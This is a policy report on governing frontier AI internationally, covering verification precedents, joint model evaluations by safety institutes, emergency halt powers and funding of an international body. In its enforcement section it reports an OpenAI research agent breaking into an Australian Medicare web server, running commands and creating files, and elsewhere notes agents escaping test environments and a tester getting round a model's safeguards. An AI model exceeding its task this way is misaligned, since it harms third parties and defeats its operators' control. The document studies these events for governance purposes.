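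Computing power is the nearest AI equivalent of nuclear material, since a data centre has a known number of chips and limited hours in which to use them. A national institute could add up the training runs that companies declare and compare the total with cloud providers' billing records, which Ansari rates as usable today. So far, regulators have relied on computation figures that companies report themselves. Chips that count their own operations would provide better evidence, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The comparison with nuclear material doesn't extend to the theft of trained models, because a thief can copy a model without leaving the gap in the accounts that stolen plutonium would.

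The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) depends on national authorities in a similar way. These authorities collect declarations from chemical companies, send them to the OPCW and accompany its inspectors on site. A company may cover equipment that has no bearing on the inspection. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection, which only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop. No state has ever done so, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

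The OPCW sends samples to at least two national laboratories for chemical analysis. A laboratory qualifies only by passing regular tests on samples whose contents the organisers already know. An international AI body could test national institutes in the same way, by giving them a model with deliberately hidden abilities and seeing which institutes found those abilities.

ICAO audits states, not airlines. All member states have had to accept these audits since 1999. At first the audits covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. From 2005 ICAO extended them to other safety areas, including accident investigation. Auditors ask for evidence, for example of how a national inspector followed up a fault at an airline. Auditing states takes few staff and exposes few trade secrets, and it is one of the models for jurisdictional certification. Its weakness is that a regulator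 with good laws and procedures can still make a bad decision about one aircraft.

### Three ways to divide the testing

An international body could test frontier models with its own evaluators. Alternatively, national institutes could test models from their own countries, and other governments could recognise the results. A third option is joint teams of evaluators from the host state, another national institute and the international body.

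Central testing would do most to keep a host state from being lenient with its own developers, and each model would go through one set of tests. But it would depend most on the host state's permission. Another order like the US directive to Anthropic would shut out most of an international staff. Recruitment would also be difficult because the existing teams are small, and a new body would probably hire people away from the institutes it was meant to support.

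State secrets are a further obstacle, because some tests of whether a model can help build weapons draw on classified knowledge. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA used experts from nuclear-armed countries to handle the bomb designs. An AI body could restrict its most sensitive tests in the same way, but the few countries with suitable experts would then be doing work the body was meant to do for everyone.

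Mutual recognition already works for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have had to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods. Each government inspects its own laboratories, and visiting teams from other countries check the inspectors. By the OECD's own estimate, this saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical, and the same separation between testing and approval would suit AI.

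For frontier AI, recognition would leave model weights and classified test questions in the host state and use existing staff. However, Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that companies may be less willing to submit models voluntarily if an institute shares its findings widely, and that governments might share results on national security with only some members. A country like Kenya might then receive little more than a statement that a model had passed.

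The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when countries rely on a foreign manufacturer's home regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking, and authorities elsewhere had largely accepted its approval. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European officials then did their own review before letting it fly again. They had the experts to do this, but most countries would have nobody to repeat a test of a frontier model.

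Joint teams have a precedent in the nuclear inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, often together with the IAEA. Brazil still refused to show its uranium centrifuges in full, citing trade secrets. In 2004 it agreed with the IAEA that the machines would stay partly behind panels while inspectors examined the pipes and measured the uranium going in and out.

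AI evaluators could query a model without seeing how the developer built it, which is called black-box access. An OECD.AI commentary, *AI Safety Institutes*, notes that thorough evaluations may need more, such as white-box access to the model's internal workings. In a joint team, host-state evaluators could run the white-box tests while their foreign colleagues helped choose the tests and observed the results.

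A host state could still obstruct a joint team. States may object to individual IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. Joint teams also need more people for each test than mutual recognition does, and no one on the team can overrule the others.

| | Central testing | Mutual recognition | Joint teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Hardest to obtain | Host institute only, often by agreement | Supervised, on the host state's territory |
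| Trade secrets | Most exposed | Least exposed | Foreign evaluators see a limited part |
| State secrets | Governments likely to withhold them | Stay in the host state | Cleared members only |
| Scarce staff | Competes with national institutes | Uses existing teams | Borrows from several institutes |
| Duplicated work | Little | Little, if others trust the result | Little, after extra coordination |
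| Temptation to go easy | Weakest | Strongest | Foreign members can object |

On balance, joint teams look best for the few most capable models, where a lenient test would do the most damage. Mutual recognition would be enough for the rest. Scholefield and colleagues want to go further and give an international network of institutes the authority to pause development after a failed audit. That would turn the evaluators into regulators, which might make developers less willing to cooperate with them.

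### What joint tests by the institutes have shown

Both mutual recognition and joint teams require institutes to get the same result when they test the same thing. The international network of institutes has published three joint exercises on this question. In the first, at the end of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B. Their scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, despite using the same broad method. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software read the model's answers and how long an answer could be. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4.

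On a reading test, the American institute measured a model's score as 82.7 and the British institute measured it as 73.3, because the Americans had put more work into the instructions they gave the model. Both scores were correct, but the American score was closer to the best the model could do, while the British score was closer to what it did with simple instructions. If the threshold for a capability had been 80, the two institutes would have placed the same model on different sides of it.

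Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not take part, although the exercise used its institute's version of one set of tasks. The exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the other in about 23 percent.

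People from the institutes and two other AI models judged each run. The AI judges disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. An institute that saved money by using only an AI judge could therefore report the same agent as safer than an institute with human reviewers would. Each agent had only one run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

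In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two openly released models on two sets of hacking tasks, one of 40 tasks and one of 79. All three began from the same settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or leaving out a tool made little difference to the success rate, and doubling the amount of text a model could read and write made almost none. But in the set of 79, about half the tasks were solved on some attempts and not on others, so a single attempt at each task would be a poor basis for comparing models.

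More surprisingly, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One task named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues think such faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. In a safety test, underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

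The exercises are good evidence that institutes can explain differences between their results if they share code and full records. But the first exercise and the cybersecurity tests used openly available models. A developer may not let an institute share the same records for an unreleased model, so results on the models that matter most could be harder to reconcile.

The network (NAAIMES) published its first agreed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), on 24 July 2026. The guidance says that evaluators comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but may adapt their instructions to each model to find out the most it can do. It covers automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps human users, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Most evidence about catastrophic risk would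 come from the tests it omits. The network intends to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises earlier discussions in which members agreed that evaluators should document their methods so that others can repeat the work. They did not agree on what information to withhold or how flexible report templates should be. Both questions would have to be settled before governments could recognise each other's tests.

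Joint work also does not give participants equal roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling answers to designing tasks on fraud, but no document shows it running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not give a country the means to repeat it. A joint team with a Kenyan member would therefore be a weak check on the host state unless that member could choose tests and see the raw results.

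China is not in the network, but the Chinese experts involved in the World Internet Conference seem to want something similar, since the conference also calls for coordinated evaluations with comparable results. The conference's review of 24 countries found that most were weaker in testing and verification than in laws and institutions.

### One model, from notification to report

Suppose the United States has joined an arrangement with joint teams, and an American developer plans to train a model called Alder with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, above the notification threshold of 10²⁶. Alder and all the numbers and deadlines below are invented.

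Two months before training starts, the developer notifies CAISI. It reports how much computation it plans to use, which data centre it will train in and how it will protect the weights, but not the model's design. CAISI checks the planned computation against the data centre's records of chips and electricity, then sends a short notice to the international body. The body forms a team of four evaluators from CAISI, two from UK AISI and two of its own. The US government may reject individual evaluators, but the final report will mention any rejections.

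While Alder is training, the team writes a test plan that sets the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts and the score that triggers further duties. The American and British evaluators separately try the plan on an openly available model and resolve any difference between their results. They also check that the test environment has no route to the internet, so that Alder cannot escape as OpenAI's agents did.

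Alder's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluators work there through monitored terminals. Americans with security clearance run the tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons, and a cleared British colleague observes. The international body's evaluators learn only whether Alder crossed the threshold and how certain the result is.

In the cybersecurity test, Alder makes ten attempts at each of 80 tasks. CAISI counts 248 successes in 800 attempts, or 31 percent, which is below the 35 percent threshold. The British evaluators read the records and find that six tasks had missing files, so all 60 attempts at them failed. Without these tasks, the score is 248 out of 740, or 33.5 percent. They also find that many attempts reached the limit on text while they were making progress. With a higher limit, Alder succeeds 274 times out of 740, or 37 percent, and crosses the threshold.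 CAISI might have found both problems on its own, but it would have had less reason to look for them.

The team publishes a summary with the scores, settings and uncertainty. Member institutes receive a longer version without the details that would help an attacker, and the classified annex stays in Washington. If the evaluators disagree, each side can add its own conclusion.

Under the American law in this example, crossing 35 percent obliges the developer to pay for a longer study of how much Alder helps inexperienced attackers and to finish it before release. Crossing 35 percent does not prove that Alder is dangerous. The developer must notify CAISI again if it later gives Alder substantial further training, even if that training uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

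## Who should punish breaches, and what if a government refuses?

A court can fine a company, seize its assets or imprison its managers if the police can reach them, but nobody can do this to a government. Other governments can only withhold something it wants, such as trade, flights or technology. Most proposals for an international AI body leave it to states to punish companies, so they work only if the host state is willing to act or other states can make it act. Two incidents six days apart in June 2026 showed how much depends on the host state.

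### A breach in another country

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

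Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The delay in reporting the breach was worse than the damage it did. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company told Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by writing to an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office didn't hear of it for another nine days, which was Australia's fault.

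The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A rule that relies on victims to complain would therefore miss some breaches.

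Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conveyed his government's "extreme concern" to OpenAI. His government has also been examining whether the breach broke Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. Australian computer-crime law can cover acts abroad that affect computers in Australia. But its offences generally require that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show if the company did not know what its agent was doing.

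Even if Australia prosecuted OpenAI successfully, it might not be able to collect the fine. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so Australia could collect only from OpenAI's assets in Australia or in a country willing to help. It could also threaten to restrict OpenAI's business in Australia. Australia is a rich market that OpenAI wants to keep, which probably helps to explain why a senior executive flew in to apologise. A poorer country with the same complaint might have received only the email. The host state could easily penalise the company but had less reason to, because the damaged server and the angry voters were both abroad.

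### An order that reached every user

The US government had just shown how quickly a host state can act when it wants to. The Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreigners from using the models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

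The controls lasted 18 days. The department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. In return, Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

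The two sides still disagree about whether the danger justified the order, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

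The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law can require a licence to release technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive only answers, never the model's weights or code, and that the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers. The essay considers this reply weak, because the rules do not count releasing a finished program to a foreigner as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible, but thinks Congress should set proper standards and a process if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

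S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order or needed to. He added that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not voluntarily share new models with the government. The threat seems to have worked. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners the administration had approved.

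*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that Europeans shouldn't read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That may well be right, but European customers lost the models whatever the motive. The order's wording also covered British evaluators at UK AISI, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

### Four ways to press a government

International organisations can press governments without imposing an official penalty, and one of the most effective ways is to publicly list the countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes a grey list of countries that have agreed to fix weak controls and a black list of countries with the most serious failings. Foreign banks then check business with a listed country more closely, or avoid it. In a 2021 working paper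 for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. Some earlier studies of such lists found little or no effect, and listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, which may account for part of the fall.

Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. In that time it passed a series of laws and carried out 34 required actions. Its courts also convicted Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, of financing terrorism. Pakistan had long been reluctant to prosecute him, so his conviction is fairly good evidence that the listing mattered.

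The lists have had much less effect on countries that were already cut off from foreign banks, such as North Korea. They are also hard to use against powerful states, because the FATF decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine, but did not blacklist it despite repeated Ukrainian requests. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership. The United States avoided being listed because it did better in other areas. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies.

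American aviation safety ratings put pressure on governments through their airlines. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, airlines from its country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights. India lost its top rating in January 2014, hired more inspectors and regained it 14 months later. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and needed more than two years and a new aviation law to regain it. During that time, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States as travel recovered from the pandemic, although their American competitors could add routes between the two countries.

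A lower rating puts pressure only on countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States. Bangladesh kept the lower rating for over a decade. When the United States downgraded Russia in April 2022, it had already banned Russian aircraft from its airspace, so the downgrade removed no further access. The programme also cannot penalise failures by the American regulator itself. After the second 737 MAX crash, other countries could ground the aircraft, but they had no rating for the United States that they could lower.

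If a state breaks its nuclear commitments, the International Atomic Energy Agency can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The agency's board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. In 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. American and European sanctions on oil and banking went further than the Council's and probably did more damage, so the referral mattered partly because it helped justify them. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

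Other referrals achieved less. The board reported North Korea in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions for its nuclear programme until after its first nuclear test in October 2006. In 2011 the board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor. Russia and China, which can veto the Council's resolutions, voted against the referral, and the Council did nothing. The five countries with a veto are also the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so the system has never threatened the states with the most dangerous technology.

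The Iran agreement included a way around the veto. Any of several participants could demand the return of the old UN sanctions, which would then resume automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. A veto could therefore only help the side that wanted sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which limited their effect.

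The European Union comes closest to punishing governments the way a court punishes companies. If a member state breaks EU law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, and if the state ignores the judgment, the court can order it to pay. This can take years. Greece lost a case about a rubbish dump in Crete in 1992 but did not begin to owe €20,000 a day until 2000. The court has punished large states too. In 2005 it fined France €20 million, plus almost €58 million for every further six months it failed to comply, because French authorities had failed for years to stop the sale of undersized fish.

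Poland and Hungary both refused to pay fines imposed by the EU's Court of Justice, so the European Commission deducted the money from their EU funds. In October 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, over its treatment of asylum seekers. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 but changed only some of the rules behind it, and the court halved the daily fine. The Commission had also held back tens of billions of euros in pandemic recovery money, which probably worried the Polish government more than the fine did. Hungary kept its policy for a long time while the debt grew.

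Large states avoid punishment more easily when governments decide on it than when judges do. In November 2003, EU finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany, which had both broken the limit on budget deficits. In the fishing case, judges made the decision and France could not avoid punishment. A similar court for AI would need the United States and China to accept its authority beforehand, and neither usually gives an international court such power over its security.

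### Closing markets to AI companies

The closest AI equivalent of an aviation downgrade is keeping a country's models off foreign markets. The EU can already restrict a model's sale under the AI Act, and other governments could pass their own laws. Such restrictions need no permission from the host state, and they avoid the problem of collecting a fine abroad because the developer loses future sales instead of money it has already earned.

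Whether a developer gives in to the threat of a ban depends on the market's size and how credible the threat is. As an invented example, suppose a group of countries provides 30 percent of a developer's profits, and complying with their rules would cost it 5 percent. A company that cared only about money would comply if it thought the chance of a ban was more than one in six (5/30). If a single country provided only 2 percent of the profits, the company would not comply even if it were sure of a ban, because complying would cost more than losing that market. This is why LaForge and Orr's plan for middle powers relies on a combined market.

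The June suspension gives some idea of how a ban would hurt the countries that impose it. Anthropic said it had to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people, but customers could still use its older models or competitors' models. Europe could probably manage without one dangerous model for a few weeks, but to punish the US government it would also have to exclude models from careful American developers. European companies would then have to rely on weaker domestic models or on Chinese ones, which would create other risks.

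The United States would probably retaliate against a ban on American AI models. In June 2025, Canada cancelled its tax on large digital companies just before the first payments were due, after President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The tax was a domestic law that applied to Canada's own market. A ban would be a bigger provocation, so a small country could hardly impose one alone. Even the EU would have to consider its dependence on American cloud services and military help.

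After an accident during development, a market ban can also affect a product that did not cause it. Australia could have punished OpenAI for the Medicare breach by restricting ChatGPT, but this would have hurt Australian users over a breach that ChatGPT did not cause.

### Withholding advanced chips

Unlike a sales ban, a chip embargo directly affects development. But only the few governments that Belfield's plan relies on can impose one. An embargo would be most useful against a middle power that hoped to build frontier models without any rules, such as a rich state that had bought its first large data centres from abroad.

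The threat is weaker against China because the United States already restricts exports of its best chips there. The sanction would therefore put pressure on China only if the countries imposing it were prepared to relax it in return for compliance. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate AI at home. Even if controls cannot stop the spread, they could delay a rival or raise its costs, which may be enough to start negotiations.

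Export restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. After the United States restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion in a single quarter. Later that year the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. In November both governments suspended these measures for a year. According to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global, the United States had added no company to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. This doesn't prove that Chinese pressure caused the gap, but it suggests that a great power can make an embargo too damaging for the other country to continue.

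No group of states could easily withhold chips from the United States, since most chip designs are American and some of the Dutch machines that make chips contain American parts. If an international body had to approve an embargo, an American veto would also stop it, but the United States would be less likely to join the body without a veto.

Members of an international body can refuse to trade with a country that stays out of it. Most countries on the FATF's grey list are not full members and have no vote on its decisions. Such pressure on non-members is effective, but countries that had no part in making the rules tend to resent it. An AI body could reduce the resentment by giving each listed state a hearing and publishing the changes it must make.

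It could also borrow the automatic procedure from the Iran agreement. A state that failed an audit would lose its certificate after six months unless members voted to renew it, so one friendly government could not block the loss with a veto. Each member would still decide whether to enforce the loss. On the evidence so far, such a system could discipline most countries. It might embarrass the United States or China, but could not force either to punish a developer it wanted to protect.

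### Who should be able to halt a model

If a model is about to cause serious harm, somebody has to be able to stop it within hours, and putting pressure on a government is too slow. Several proposals in the United States would replace the export directive with a clearer power, but none is law. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the original version of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

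Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. A regulated company has an obvious interest in a high threshold and a single judge, particularly after what happened in June.

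| Power | Who decides | Condition | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive of June 2026 | Commerce Department | No published standard | Unclear; lifted after 18 days | No other department had to agree; courts can hear challenges |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Hearing on request, then federal courts |
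| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A covered incident | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington | Imminent threat at a similar level of harm | Not reported | A judge decides beforehand |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed limits. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. Each order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding, and would have to justify the order at a hearing. These rules would have made the June dispute easier to settle, but not necessarily shorter, since it lasted 18 days and a provisional order may last 45.

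The FRONTIER Act may also leave a loophole. It would be the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Department could perhaps still cite a different reason, foreign access to sensitive technology, and send another export letter. Anthropic's draft closes this loophole by barring every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model.

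The fines are small compared with the value of a leading AI company. Disobeying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for one violation over 90 days. That total is less than a thousandth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic this year. The AI Kill Switch Act would double the daily maximum. The FRONTIER Act also includes criminal charges for wilful violations, which would probably worry a chief executive more.

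Neither bill would have helped Australia much. The Medicare breach fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the OpenAI agent was an unreleased model under evaluation. The FRONTIER Act might have required OpenAI to report the incident as a loss of control, but the report would have gone to an American official, with no duty to tell the Australian government.

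The host state should still hold the emergency power, but a judge could approve an order beforehand without delaying it too long. American federal judges can already issue temporary orders before hearing the other side, and these normally expire after 14 days. In the rare case where even a few hours matter, a minister could act first and go to a judge within, say, three days. The order should lapse after 45 days unless the government publishes evidence that the danger continues, with secret details going only to the judge.

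Other governments need a way to ask for a halt. The affected state could send its evidence to the host state and the international body at the same time, and the host state would have to answer in writing within 72 hours. If it refused, the body could publish the request and the reply, and warn institutes and network operators everywhere. The body would also review every halt afterwards, including excessive ones like the one in June. The UN Security Council is the only international body that could in theory order a government to stop a model, but the two main host states can both veto such an order.

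A halt also has to be technically possible. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos within hours because customers used the models through its own servers. Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, so any emergency power over open-weight models has to be used before release, when the evidence of harm is weakest.

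## What would an international AI body cost, and who could pay?

An international body that audits states, helps test models and reviews emergency halts would need staff and computing power. It would probably cost a few hundred million dollars a year, which governments could easily afford. But most proposals for such a body do not say who would pay, and members of existing organisations often pay late, attach conditions to their funding or leave.

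### What comparable organisations spend

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) uses the budgets of twenty international organisations to estimate what an AI body would cost in each of six roles.

| Role | Estimated cost per year | Comparison or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | The UN's climate panel spends about $10 million but relies on volunteers |
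| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million | Governments may refuse to give up decisions, whatever the budget |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | The IAEA is the usual model |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | Existing bodies with expertise in one sector would need part of the money |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | Computing power and researchers are expensive |
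| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Access to a model can be cheaper to share than vaccines |

Curl calls existing budgets imperfect proxies. Climate scientists, for example, publish their main reports every five to seven years, whereas an AI panel would have to update its reports much more often and so would need to pay its experts. He also thinks a lack of money is often not the main obstacle, because a larger budget would not make future AI capabilities predictable or persuade the few countries that control the chip supply to share that control. His figure for research seems high for a body that studied only risks, because testing existing models takes far less computing power than training new ones. He notes that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does cutting-edge research and spends only $30 million a year on computing.

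Budgets for 2026 broadly fit his range for enforcing standards. The OPCW (2025) approved €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million (roughly $500 million), including €171.4 million for verification. ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025) provides CAD 120.1 million for 2026 (less than US$100 million). The IMO will spend £43.4 million. Assessed contributions cover 87 to 99 percent of each budget.

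These sums are what members agreed to pay, which can be much less than the work costs. ICAO calculated that its full plan for 2026 to 2028 would cost CAD 703.5 million, but its regular budget for those years is CAD 376.6 million. It also receives premises worth about CAD 28 million a year from host governments and borrowed staff worth about CAD 10 million. The IAEA lists €187.6 million of work for 2026 that its regular budget doesn't cover and that depends on donors.

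Members of both organisations have also resisted increases. The IAEA's budget for 2026 and 2027 has "zero nominal growth", so members pay the same sum as before, with no allowance for inflation. The agency had asked for an inflation adjustment of 3.8 percent a year, and losing it will cost €51 million over the two years. In May 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a coalition of developing countries, described the missing adjustment for 2027 as a further cut. A freeze would be harder for an AI body to manage, because the models it had to test would become larger and more capable every year.

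Salaries would be another problem. Staff account for 83 percent of ICAO's regular budget, and the average post costs roughly CAD 185,000. An AI body would have to hire people whom frontier developers pay several times as much. The examples below assume a cost of $300 million a year, slightly above the middle of Curl's range for enforcement.

Curl also offers five principles for raising the money. A member's assessed contribution should reflect what it gains from the organisation. Members that struggle to pay should get easier terms, while those that simply refuse should face penalties. The body's core work should be able to continue without any voluntary contributions, and formal rules should govern earmarked ones. The body should also earn some of its own income. Most of this is sensible, but if an AI body based contributions on members' gains, its whole budget could depend on one country.

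### When members pay late or not at all

Governments are legally required to pay their assessed contributions, but no court can force them to. Members owed the UN's regular budget $1.586 billion on 1 December 2025, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Later that month the General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than for 2025, and cut about 2,900 posts.

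The UN had little in reserve. Its Working Capital Fund, to which members advance money in proportion to their contributions, stood at $250 million for 2025 according to the United Nations, enough for less than four weeks of regular spending. In January 2026 Guterres warned members of an "imminent financial collapse". He complained, among other things, that the rules made the UN credit unspent money to members even when it was unspent only because members hadn't paid.

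The OPCW has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It had €3.4 million left over from 2023, and says most such balances have come from payments that arrived too late to spend in the year they were meant for. At the end of 2025, 32 of its members were in arrears. Late payments also left the IAEA short of cash in 2023, to a degree it called unprecedented, although its finances recovered the following year.

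Arrears do the most damage when the largest contributor owes them. At the end of 2025 the United States owed the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) about $90 million and €58 million, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025). The five next-largest contributors owed nothing. The United States had also paid only part of its 2025 dues to the CTBTO, which monitors nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). A government can therefore pressure an organisation without leaving it, by delaying payment until the organisation has to stop hiring.

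The usual penalty for not paying is the loss of voting rights, but it is slow to take effect. Under the UN Charter, a member keeps its General Assembly vote until its arrears equal the amount due for the previous two years, so even a large payer can fall almost two years behind without losing it. At the IMO, members that have not paid within a year of the due date cannot vote in Council elections or stand for a seat, although the secretary-general can grant an exemption, according to Lloyd's List. Russia, which owed the IMO £370,000, said that sanctions on its banks had prevented it from paying. An AI body with Chinese or Russian members would need a payment route that Western sanctions could not block.

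Curl suggests that an AI body could withhold scientific reports, model evaluations, computing power or emergency assistance from members that don't pay. Refusing them computing power or a seat on a committee seems reasonable. Withholding warnings and emergency help would be a mistake, because an attack that succeeds in a debtor country can spread to everyone else. He also wants to help members that cannot pay. In 2011, during Greece's debt crisis, the physics laboratory CERN suspended Greece's fees so that the country could keep funding its own research institutes without losing its membership.

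### What donors want in return

Governments often prefer voluntary contributions because they can choose the purpose and stop paying at any time. That makes these contributions a poor basis for funding a body that may have to criticise its donors. Curl reported in 2024 that voluntary contributions provided over 75 percent of the World Health Organization (WHO) budget and 95 percent of the International Organization for Migration's.

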